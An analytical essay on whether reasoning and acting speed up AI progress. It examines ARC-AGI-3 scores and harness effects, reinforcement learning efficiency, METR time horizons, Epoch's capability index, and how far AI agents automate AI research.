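The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark covers the last row of the table, goals that an agent must discover. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, describes puzzle games played on a 64 × 64 grid in 16 colours. The player has up to five keys and can also undo a move or click on a cell. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and nobody explains the rules. A model learns from the prompt only that it is playing a game and should win. It has to find out what its actions do, guess what would complete the level, and plan how to get there. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

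Anyone can play 25 of the games. The foundation keeps another 110 private, half for testing models and half for a competition. It made the private games harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them. It rejected any level that random play solved more than once in 10,000 tries.

The score compares the number of actions an agent takes with the number a person needs. Ten members of the public tried each game for the first time. For each level, the baseline h is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it. An agent that takes a actions scores

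S = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

Squaring the ratio penalises blind trial and error. If people need 10 actions, an agent that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. An unfinished level scores 0. Later levels count for more, and the score for a game can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. An agent that matched people on the first three of five levels and then got stuck would score (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%.

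A score of 30% therefore doesn't mean that an agent solved 30% of the games. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games also doesn't mean that every person did. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

The best system in a small preview round before the launch was StochasticGoose, an image-processing network trained by reinforcement learning, which scored 12.58% according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). The best language models scored below 1% at launch, then improved quickly. These are the leading results on the private games used to test models.

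| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Official |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | Official |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | Official |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
| November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% | Not stated |

ARC Prize's *Results* also lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% in November. It lists GPT-6's higher score, so the November results may also come from harnesses with the developers' own features.

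Many other models in the same list do well on the older ARC-AGI-1, where the solver sees examples and has nothing to explore, but fail on ARC-AGI-3, where they have to act. Meta's Muse Spark Open scores 89.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 0.42% on ARC-AGI-3, and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scores 96.5% and 2.55%. Evidently, a model can be good at finding a rule in given examples and still be bad at discovering rules through exploration.

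### How one model scored both 62.7% and 99.9%

The two results for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's main model at the time, come from the same games but with different ways of handling memory. The Standard harness is the same for every developer and lets the model carry forward the notes it writes in its replies. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between actions. Like Codex, it summarises a long history, a process OpenAI calls compaction.

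OpenAI had described the effect of these settings in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol did badly. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, which is enough for only about 40 pictures of the grid at one character per cell. With reasoning retained and compaction switched on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. MiniMax's M2 had similarly depended on its earlier reasoning.

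ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* breaks down Astra's results by reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly mattered. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. TNW also criticises the widespread comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the scores came from different harnesses.

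Its headline is overstated, though. Similar settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score only to 38.3%, and that was on easier games, so the model must account for most of the gap between 38.3% and 99.9%. Even on the Standard harness, scores rose from 7.8% to 62.7%.

The adapter also supplies no strategy for the games, unlike some harnesses that researchers built for ARC-AGI-3. One such harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but left it at 0.0% on another. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper treats such gains as human intelligence added by the harness's designers. Keeping a model's own thoughts is more like giving it short-term memory.

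ARC Prize still thinks that a general AI should manage with the plain interface, which also makes comparisons between companies fairer. In reply to OpenAI's July results, it defended using one standard set-up. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a further dispute about whether the older programming interface used for OpenAI's models had disadvantaged them. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result with separate labels.

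### What the game scores show about transfer

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra also took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize now reports that once a leading model has learned how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could solve the games.

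Astra's notes show part of how it did this. It invented a shorthand for each game, such as "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" for the player's position, load and direction. When a different harness let it run code, it wrote a maze solver for one game, added programs for combat and moving guards when those appeared, and used another program to check its predictions against what happened. The games contain no language, but the model used words, algebra and code to reason about them. This is good evidence for Yao's claim that reasoning helps an agent in places unlike its pretraining text.

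A score on ARC-AGI-3 is weaker evidence about how the ability arose. The March paper argued that reasoning models could automate a subject only if pretraining covered it and their answers could be checked exactly. ARC-AGI-3 meets the second condition, because a level is either complete or not. A developer could try to meet the first by generating thousands of similar games and training on them. The paper suggests that something like this happened with the two earlier versions, whether or not anyone intended it. In one run, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly referred to colour 3 as green, although its prompt contained only numbers and didn't mention the test. Deliberately unusual private games make this kind of preparation less useful, but a score can't show how much of it took place.

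The scoring also favours machines in one way. It counts only moves made in the game, so a model can imagine or calculate any number of moves before making one. Astra learned from less experience than people did, but its 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

Part of the earlier human advantage may have come from visual perception rather than learning. *DiG-bench* (2026) imitated the logic of five ARC-AGI-3 games in short strings of text. People's advantage in efficiency did not reappear, although the researchers couldn't reproduce some puzzles exactly because their logic was spatial. The foundation had argued that perception wasn't holding models back, since the right harness let Opus 4.6 solve a game it otherwise failed. Both explanations could be true if models could read the grid but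 were slow to notice what mattered in it.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested at the launch that people might later date the creation of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to around the time of this model. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports objections from researchers who attribute the record scores to heavy optimisation of the set-up. ARC Prize calls Astra meaningful progress towards generalisation but not AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and lack the complexity of the real world. An agent that can find the goal of a grid game may still be unable to work out what a new employer wants.

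### Learning on the job

An agent playing ARC-AGI-3 gets better from level to level, but each game is scored separately, so the agent gets no credit for improving from one game to the next. Yao notes in *The Second Half* that nearly all tests work this way. If a test has 500 tasks, researchers run each one separately and average the results. He thinks researchers already have methods for giving agents long-term memory but lack tests that would show the need for them.

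Some experiments let an agent keep what it learns. In *Agent Workflow Memory*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024) had an agent extract short routines from its past work on websites, such as how to find a place on a map by name, and reuse them in longer tasks. The agent completed 35.5% of tasks on WebArena, compared with 23.5% for the best earlier agent of a similar kind. Its advantage over agents without such memory was larger when the new tasks were less like the old ones.

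Memory can look even better when tasks are repetitive. *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) let models keep notes from one problem to the next. GPT-4o's success rate at making 24 from four numbers rose from about 10% to 99%, because it wrote a program to solve the puzzle, then saved and reused it. This is useful learning, but the puzzles were all of one kind, so a single program was enough.

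Storing everything works less well. *LifelongAgentBench* (2025), which gives agents long sequences of related tasks with databases and other software, found that showing them records of past attempts helped only a little, because much of the material was irrelevant and it filled the context. Summarising can also lose useful information. In *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues describe an agent that rewrote its notes after each task. After 60 tasks, the notes were 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it had achieved without notes. Compaction helped Astra within a game, but an agent that summarises its work for months has many more chances to discard information it needs.

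The other option is to keep training the model's weights, but learning new skills this way can damage older ones. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than imitation when both taught a new task equally well, because it changed the model's behaviour less. This is encouraging for agents that learn from their own work. But reinforcement learning still requires a reward for each new task, and people learn much of a job, such as which colleague to ask about expenses, without being scored.

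## How reasoning and acting could raise capabilities faster

For years, developers improved language models mainly by pretraining larger ones on more text. When models can reason and act, developers can also give a finished model tools and better supporting software, let it work longer on each task, or train it on tasks whose results a program can check.

Progress speeds up only if one of these methods keeps producing gains or makes the others work better. After a one-time gain, such as a calculator that raises a model's score by ten points, later models may also score ten points higher, but their scores rise no faster from year to year.

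### Improving a finished model

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) reviewed techniques that developers add after pretraining, including tools, prompts and agent software. Researchers had tested these techniques on different benchmarks, so the paper converted the results into one unit, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG). A technique's CEG is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without it.

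Suppose a model trained with compute C scores p on a test, and scores p* when it uses the technique. If an ordinary model would need compute C′ to score p*, then

CEG = C′ / C

Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, could use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and two other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the tools gave a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of more than 20 on those tests. Teaching Toolformer to use the tools took about 0.1% of its original training compute.

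| Technique | What it adds | CEG | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Five simple tools | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates; none on translation | Unchanged |
| WebGPT | A web browser | About 13 on long questions | Unchanged |
| Chain of thought | Written reasoning | About 9 on school mathematics | Up to 10 times higher |
| Verification | A second model picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on mathematics problems | About 200 times higher |
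| LATS | An agent that tests its code and searches for better solutions | Over 10 on programming | About 80 times higher |

These figures describe models from 2023 and earlier. Current agents already reason in words and use tools, so developers can't get the same gains again. New gains of this kind are still possible. For example, a harness that preserved GPT-6 Astra's reasoning greatly raised its score on ARC-AGI-3.

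A high CEG can also be misleading because, when more pretraining barely improves a score, even a small gain from a tool looks equivalent to a very large increase in compute. On HotpotQA, GPT-4 scored 15 points higher than GPT-3.5 with roughly ten times the training compute, and LATS scored 39 points higher than ReAct. If every tenfold increase in compute adds 15 points, LATS's CEG over ReAct is 10^(39/15), or about 400. Davidson and colleagues call this estimate very uncertain because it rests on only two models. The same method gave a CEG of 1.2 million for one mathematics system, and they call some of that system's estimates implausibly high.

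The measure can't be used when the original model can't do the task at all. An agent connected to laboratory equipment can synthesise a chemical, but no amount of pretraining would let a model do this if it could only produce text.

The best reason to expect these techniques to speed up progress is that many of them work better with stronger models. Written reasoning usually helped larger models more, and some techniques did nothing until a model was large enough. Pretraining could therefore improve a model and also make its tools and written reasoning more useful. But Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains from written reasoning in some more recent models, and they did not know how the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) changes with scale or how much several techniques add when combined.

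### Spending more computation on each task

Reasoning and acting give developers new ways to turn test-time compute into better results. A model that answers immediately has little use for extra time, but an agent can use it to write more thoughts, look things up, run tests or start again with a different plan.

AlphaCode, a programming system from 2022, shows that extra attempts can make up for less training. It wrote many programs for each problem, discarded those that failed the example tests in the question, and submitted up to ten. A version with 300 million parameters and a million attempts beat one with 9 billion parameters and 1,000 attempts, even though the larger model had taken about 100 times as much compute to train. The extra attempts made up the difference only because the system could run its programs and discard most of the bad ones.

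Reasoning models improved on this by making better use of a single, longer attempt. In August 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that GPT-4o would have needed about ten times as much pretraining to match o1, OpenAI's first full reasoning model, on three tests of science and mathematics. This figure combines the effects of OpenAI training o1 to reason by reinforcement learning and of o1 writing more before answering.

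The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord separates the effects of these two changes in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, using OpenAI's published benchmark results. He finds that developers typically have to increase reinforcement learning by a factor of 10,000 to get the same gain as from 100 times more test-time compute. They could afford such increases at first because they had used so little reinforcement learning before. As a made-up example, a large company can pay to increase this training from $10,000 to $100 million, but another 10,000-fold increase would bring the cost to $1 trillion.

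Ord concludes that most future gains from this approach must come from longer reasoning, which users pay for with every answer. If an answer costs 1 cent, 100 times more reasoning raises the price to $1, and another 100 times raises it to $100. On this view, much of the recent speed-up came from cheap early increases in reasoning that developers can't repeat for long.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly. An answer that costs $100 this year may be much cheaper next year, which would let developers keep increasing how much models reason. It also says the data on how reinforcement learning scales are limited, so Ord's ratio of 10,000 to 100 could be far off for newer models.

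More thinking doesn't always help, either. In the harness that preserved its thoughts, Astra did nearly as well on ARC-AGI-3 with no reasoning effort as with the maximum.

### Learning from tasks that a program can check

Developers have a limited amount of human writing to train on, but they can keep generating new tasks as long as they can check the results. For example, a program either passes its tests or fails them, so an agent that runs its code produces a training signal without anyone having to write it.

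Davidson and colleagues describe an early experiment in which models wrote programming puzzles and possible solutions. A Python interpreter ran the solutions, and the researchers trained the models further on the correct ones. The smallest model gained more from this than it would have from 22 times as much pretraining, although the extra training used only about 0.04% of the original compute.

The researchers also trained a small model on a larger model's solutions. The small model's score rose from 7.5% to 21.5% when it trained on unchecked solutions, and to 38.2% when it trained only on solutions that had been run and shown to work. Checking the solutions therefore more than doubled the improvement. This is direct evidence that acting can produce better training data, although checking is unusually easy in this domain.

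Reinforcement learning uses the results of a check as a reward. The amount it can learn from a reward that only says "pass" or "fail" depends on how surprising the result is. If an agent succeeds with probability p, each attempt reveals on average at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. One bit is the information in a fair coin toss, so an agent that succeeds half the time gets the maximum of 1 bit per attempt.

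An agent that succeeds 1% of the time gets much less information from each attempt. A success provides 6.6 bits but happens only once in 100 attempts. Each failure provides about 0.014 bits, since the agent was almost certain to fail. The average is 0.08 bits per attempt, about a twelfth of the 1 bit the agent would get if it succeeded half the time.

Yao's emphasis on priors can be put in terms of how much an agent learns from each attempt. An agent that types random words into Zork almost never earns a reward, so it learns almost nothing. If pretraining and written reasoning raise its success rate from 1% to 50%, the reward from each attempt carries 12 times as much information. Better models can therefore learn more from each attempt, so one improvement can speed up the next.

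The effect weakens once the agent is good at the task. At a 99% success rate, the reward again provides only 0.08 bits of information on average, because it is seldom a surprise. Developers can move on to harder tasks, but they may also need to train the agent on tasks it mostly gets right, because an agent that books the wrong flight once in 100 attempts still needs to improve.

### Ord's objection to reinforcement learning

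Ord develops this into a broader argument in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). In pretraining, a model gets feedback on every token. Picking one token out of about 100,000 takes roughly 16 bits, but a partly trained model can already predict most of this, so only about 3 bits are new to it. In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward, the model may write thousands of tokens before it gets a single bit of feedback.

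| Kind of training | Most information per token |
|---|---|
| Start of pretraining | 16 bits |
| Most of pretraining | About 3 bits |
| Reinforcement learning, 10,000 tokens per attempt | 0.0001 bits |
| Reinforcement learning, 1 million tokens per attempt | 0.000001 bits |

Early reasoning models typically used 10,000 tokens per attempt. Ord guesses that OpenAI's o3 needed about a million for tasks that take a person an hour and a half. He estimates that models gain 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information from such attempts than from pretraining.

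The problem gets worse as tasks get longer. An agent training on month-long projects would get at most 1 bit of information from each project. A developer could run 1,000 copies at once to get results sooner, but would have to pay for all 1,000. If a task twice as long takes twice as many tokens, the agent gets half as much information per token. This works against acceleration, because training gets more expensive just as agents start to attempt more valuable work.

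Ord raises some objections to his own argument. His figures are upper limits, and a model may learn much less in either kind of training. Some bits are also more useful than others. A bit that tells a model whether a repaired program works is worth more than most of the bits in the exact wording of a hasty website comment. Developers can also give partial credit, such as a point for each test that a program passes, although Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from such a score.

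Ord thinks reinforcement learning has succeeded despite this inefficiency because developers use it for narrow purposes. A small amount of information can make a model excellent at mathematics if the model already has the background knowledge. He expects the inefficiency to limit transfer, so that skills developers didn't train improve less.

His argument is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can't replace pretraining as a source of broad knowledge. It's weaker evidence about how fast agents will improve, because the number of bits is a poor guide to what a model can do with them. For example, after very little training in using a calculator, Toolformer could do arithmetic it had previously got wrong.

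### Why small gains in reliability matter on long tasks

Suppose an agent completes each step correctly with probability 1 − ε, and any error ruins the task. The number of steps it can complete with even odds is

n = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − ε) ≈ 0.69 / ε

If an agent must get every step right and its errors are independent, 99% reliability per step lets it finish a task of about 69 steps half the time. With 99.5% reliability, that length rises to about 138 steps. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the length of the task, but on a test of single steps it would raise the score by only half a percentage point.

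An agent with 99% reliability per step has a 50% chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps. If developers halved its error rate every year, that length would double every year, to 138 steps and then 276, so steady gains in reliability would produce exponential growth in task length. Users who need an 80% chance of success would see the same growth, but starting from about 22 steps.

Acting helps because an agent can often see that it has made a mistake. An agent that makes an error on 1% of steps but finds and repairs 90% of its errors has an effective error rate of 0.1% and a reach of about 690 steps. Reasoning can help it work out what went wrong. But the agents in *OSWorld 2.0* spent little effort on finding their own mistakes, so they probably got only part of this benefit.

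The formula assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every step. But a real task can contain one step that an agent almost never gets right, such as noticing that two receipts are for the same meal, and making the other steps more reliable won't help much. Repeated errors may also become harder to remove as they become rarer, partly because rewards provide little information when the agent nearly always succeeds.

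### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a person instead of by the number of steps. It times skilled people on software and research tasks and has models attempt the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a person takes to do tasks that METR estimates the model completes half the time. An agent with a one-hour horizon might take five minutes or three hours to finish a task that takes a person an hour.

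A dashboard by Globaia shows the longest horizon growing from 2 seconds in 2019 to roughly 17 hours in April 2026. That is about 15 doublings in seven years, or one every five to six months on average.

Recent growth has been faster, but how much faster depends on the start date chosen for the trend. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives these doubling times. The last column shows how much growth each would produce in a year.

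| Start of the trend | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | About 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

A later start date captures recent changes better but leaves fewer models to estimate the trend from, so one unusually good or bad model has more influence. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. That is longer than 89 days but still much shorter than the doubling time for the trend since 2019.

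METR corrected its method in March 2026, lowering recent models' horizons by up to 20%. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or a month's progress at the fastest rate in the table. This has little effect on the trend over several years, but it can affect a comparison between two recent models.

More seriously, METR considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, researchers need enough tasks that it can complete and enough that are too hard for it. When a model completes nearly every task, its estimated horizon depends largely on a few of the longest ones, and a lucky success on one of them could add hours to the estimate. METR's test can show that the best models of 2026 have long horizons, but it can't show whether the horizon is still doubling at the same rate.

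Zhu and Cai add that the tasks are cleaner than ordinary work and that many users need a success rate far above 50%. They also warn against treating the horizon as how long someone can safely leave an agent unattended. They still consider it a useful sign of improved competence, and report that the researchers who introduced the measure attribute its growth partly to improvements in reasoning, tool use, reliability and the ability to adapt to mistakes. These are the abilities one would expect to matter if the argument for language agents is right.

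### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, which lets researchers compare models that didn't take exactly the same tests. Epoch built a related index from mathematics tests that shows how such a scale can work. It gives model i an ability θᵢ and question j a difficulty bⱼ, and predicts the chance of a correct answer as

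P = 1 / (1 + e^(−aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ)))

where aⱼ measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If aⱼ is 1, a model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it. A model one unit better has a 73% chance, and a model two units better has an 88% chance. Epoch then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, as they do on the ECI.

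A ten-point rise near the top of Epoch's index may not represent the same improvement as one near the bottom, so the claim that progress has doubled in speed depends partly on how Epoch built the index.

Epoch AI estimated that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, although it warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. In a later analysis, with data up to September 2026, it found that the best score rose by 14 points a year among reasoning models and 6 points a year among non-reasoning models.

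Since late 2024, the reasoning models' scores on the ECI have risen in a straight line. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026. Epoch's page on GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) lists a score of 167, close to the 165 predicted by the line. This looks like a single change to a faster rate, and it doesn't support the stronger claim that progress speeds up every year. But a straight line on the ECI is compatible with exponential growth in METR's horizon, because the two scales measure different things.

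### Whether reasoning caused the speed-up

Epoch AI has become somewhat more willing to credit reasoning models with the faster rise in AI capabilities. Its first analysis said only that the faster rise "roughly coincides" with their arrival and with a greater focus on reinforcement learning, but *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) says that reasoning models "seemingly" drove the change.

That report tested how well eight kinds of trend predicted later results from earlier ones on four measures. Progress sped up on three of them, the ECI, METR's horizon and the mathematics index. Across these three, fitting separate straight lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models had a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. Several other curves also fitted each measure well, so Epoch AI couldn't settle on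 an exact growth rate.

The dates don't fit perfectly. Epoch's first analysis placed the change in the ECI in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning models. It found a similar change in October 2024, when METR's horizon began growing 40% faster. These estimates can easily be off by some months, but the April date makes it possible that the change in the ECI had another cause.

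A bigger problem is that several things changed at around the same time. Developers began to train models to write out their reasoning, but they also used much more reinforcement learning and test-time compute, along with better data and harnesses. A graph of scores over time shows only the combined effect of these changes. In its September analysis, Epoch also counted every model released after GPT-4.5 in February 2025 as a reasoning model, so from that point on, the comparison between types of model is a comparison between newer and older models.

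Comparing models with the same pretraining is a better test. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 from the same pretrained model as DeepSeek-V3, and in July 2025 Alibaba released two versions of one Qwen3 model, one of which reasoned before answering. These are their scores in Epoch AI's data.

| Pair | Without long reasoning | With long reasoning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 133.1 | 139.7 | 6.6 |
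| Qwen3-235B, July 2025 | 139.0 | 144.8 | 5.7 |

The gain of about six points matches what non-reasoning models typically gained in a year. More pretraining can't explain it, because both models in each pair started from the same pretraining. Differences in their later training data could explain part of it. The pairs are therefore good evidence that reasoning and the training that goes with it caused a jump in performance, but they can't show that reasoning and its training also sped up later progress.

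A developer could test that by training such pairs at several levels of pretraining and seeing whether the gap grows. Ord provides some indirect evidence. He observes that developers increased pretraining by a factor of about a million from GPT-1 to GPT-4 but had made little further progress in scaling it up by late 2025. If he is right, larger pretraining runs probably don't explain the faster rise over that period, while more compute for reinforcement learning and for each answer could plausibly explain it.

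Epoch's fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no speed-up. It tests whether a model can write working machine-learning code in five attempts without outside tools. Epoch suggests that recent training hasn't focused on such restricted conditions, though it had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models. The three measures that did speed up mostly involve mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer and developers have concentrated their training. This fits the account of checkable rewards well, but progress in law, teaching or management may therefore not have sped up as much.

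None of this is strong evidence about the effect of action separate from reasoning. The clearest evidence about action comes from experiments that keep the model fixed. In SWE-agent's experiments, for example, a better interface alone raised the share of software faults that GPT-4 Turbo fixed. Those gains were also one-time.

### The utility problem

Yao points out in *The Second Half* that AI has won gold medals in olympiad mathematics and beaten most people at the bar exam without changing the economy much. He calls this the "utility problem" and the most important problem in AI. In his view, making a model more intelligent used to make it more useful almost automatically. He thinks developers can now reliably raise scores on ordinary tests, so the remaining difficulty is that those tests leave out much of real work, such as dealing with people and learning on the job.

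Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) makes a similar complaint about using benchmarks to predict when AI will do people's jobs. The complaint covers even GDPval, an OpenAI test that hundreds of experts helped build from realistic tasks across the US economy.

AI has become a larger business since Yao wrote in 2025. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 459*, summarises a paper by economists from the University of Virginia, Anthropic and the Bank of Canada as showing that the US "AI economy" is growing by 2,000% a year. The economists also try to explain why this growth is hard to see in GDP. Part of the reason may be that the industry started as a very small share of the economy. If that share were 0.01%, a year of 2,000% growth would raise it to only about 0.2%. It remains unclear whether the rest of the economy will benefit. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the subject.

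Software is a good place to look for wider benefits because agents program well and each stage of the work leaves records. A 2026 study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

One possible reason is that writing code is only part of producing software. Suppose coding takes 36% of the work behind a release, and an agent makes it 2.8 times as fast, a 180% increase. If people still decide what to build, review the code and deal with users at the old speed, the whole process takes 77% as long and releases rise by 30%. Even if coding took no time at all, releases would rise by only 56%. The 36% share is invented, and more coding activity doesn't necessarily mean faster coding,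 but the example shows how a large gain on one kind of task can lead to a much smaller gain in finished products. The lack of a matching rise in downloads suggests a further limit, since an agent can help a company release more programs without giving people more reason to use them.

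## Agents that do AI research

Agents could have a larger effect if they help to make the next AI model. An agent that can read papers, reason about them, write code, run experiments and report the results can do part of an AI researcher's job. If its work leads to a better model, that model can power a better agent, which speeds up the next round of research. This is the strongest version of the claim that language agents make AI capabilities grow faster, because each gain would help to produce the next.

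This is usually called recursive self-improvement, but people use the term in different ways. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reserves it for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor without people, and says that no system can do this yet. Others apply it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that this could describe almost any technology in history. They ask the narrower question of whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the supply of human researchers and computing power stopped growing.

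### Around the loop

Suppose a company wants its next model to cost less to train. A researcher asks an agent whether the model could store some of its numbers less precisely without getting worse. The agent reads earlier work, reasons that rounding errors will matter most in a few layers, and changes the training code to use lower precision in the others. It trains ten small models. When one run fails, the agent finds the cause in the logs and repeats the run, then writes a report. People then test the change on a larger model and add it to the company's main training run.

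OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses a scheme from Epoch AI to sort agents' work into six phases. The other columns here apply these phases to the example.

| Phase | In the example | What the agent mainly needs | What can hold it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide | Choose a problem worth solving | Reasoning | Poor judgement about what to study |
| Design | Read earlier work and plan a test | Language and reasoning | A test that can't settle the question |
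| Build | Change the training code | Reasoning and action | Bugs |
| Run | Train the small models | Action | Scarce computing power and slow experiments |
| Analyse | Work out why one model failed | Reasoning and action | Mistaking chance for a real effect |
| Communicate | Write the report | Language | The time people need to check it |

AI experiments can use far more computing power than training the final model. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs and the rest into experiments. An agent that writes an experiment in ten minutes instead of a day may still have to wait a week for the result. The agent's reasoning also uses chips that could have run another experiment.

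Anthropic reports that human code review became a bottleneck once the company began producing more code. Humans also still make most of the decisions about what to study. Between January and August 2026, OpenAI researchers increased their use of agents in all six phases, but high-level planning still made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote.

### The limit on partial automation

The limit that faster coding puts on software releases applies to AI research too, and a general formula shows how much these bottlenecks matter. Let s be the share of research time that AI reduces to nothing, while the rest takes as long as before. Total speed rises by a factor of

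1 / (1 − s)

| Share that becomes instantaneous | Total speed |
|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

If AI makes a share s of research work k times faster, Amdahl's law gives an overall speedup of 1 / (1 − s + s/k). For example, making 80% of the work eight times as fast speeds up the whole by a factor of 3.3.

Automating the last few percent of research speeds it up the most. Automating the first half of the work doubles the speed, and so does going from 98% to 99%. A laboratory could therefore automate most of its research with only a modest effect on its pace, then speed up sharply as it automates the last human tasks. But research can also accelerate substantially well before that point, a possibility METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking.

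Anthropic argues that its evidence implies "compounding acceleration" even if its model Claude never learns to choose good research problems, because people would spend most of their time on the small part of the work that sets the direction. This could make research much faster, but the gains would not necessarily compound. If setting the direction takes 5% of the original time and everything else becomes instantaneous, research runs 20 times as fast and then stays at that speed. To speed it up again, people would have to decide faster or make decisions that each direct more useful work.

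### What the laboratories have measured

No laboratory has published a figure for s. The closest measure is probably Anthropic's R&D Automation Index of September 2026, described in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without people. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

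Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90%, and did none of the measured work entirely on its own. Putting 26% into the formula gives 1.35, but AL4 work still takes up a supervisor's time, and AL3 work may save some time too. Anthropic based the index on internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models to make the ratings, so outsiders can't easily check it.

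Claude's share of the code merged into Anthropic's main codebase is an even less direct measure of s. It had passed 80% by May 2026, but it counts lines of code rather than hours of work, and writing code is only part of research. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, which Anthropic says "almost certainly" overstates the gain in productivity.

In a note published by METR, Kwa (2026) tried to work out what the eightfold increase implies for a researcher's effective output. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, standard economic models all imply that this output more than doubles. Kwa says this is a personal opinion and that others at METR disagree.

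Anthropic's staff gave a higher figure in a March 2026 poll of 130 people on its research teams. Their median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with AI as they would have without it. Anthropic expects the true gain to be somewhat lower, since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. METR had judged an earlier staff survey to be weak evidence, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions.

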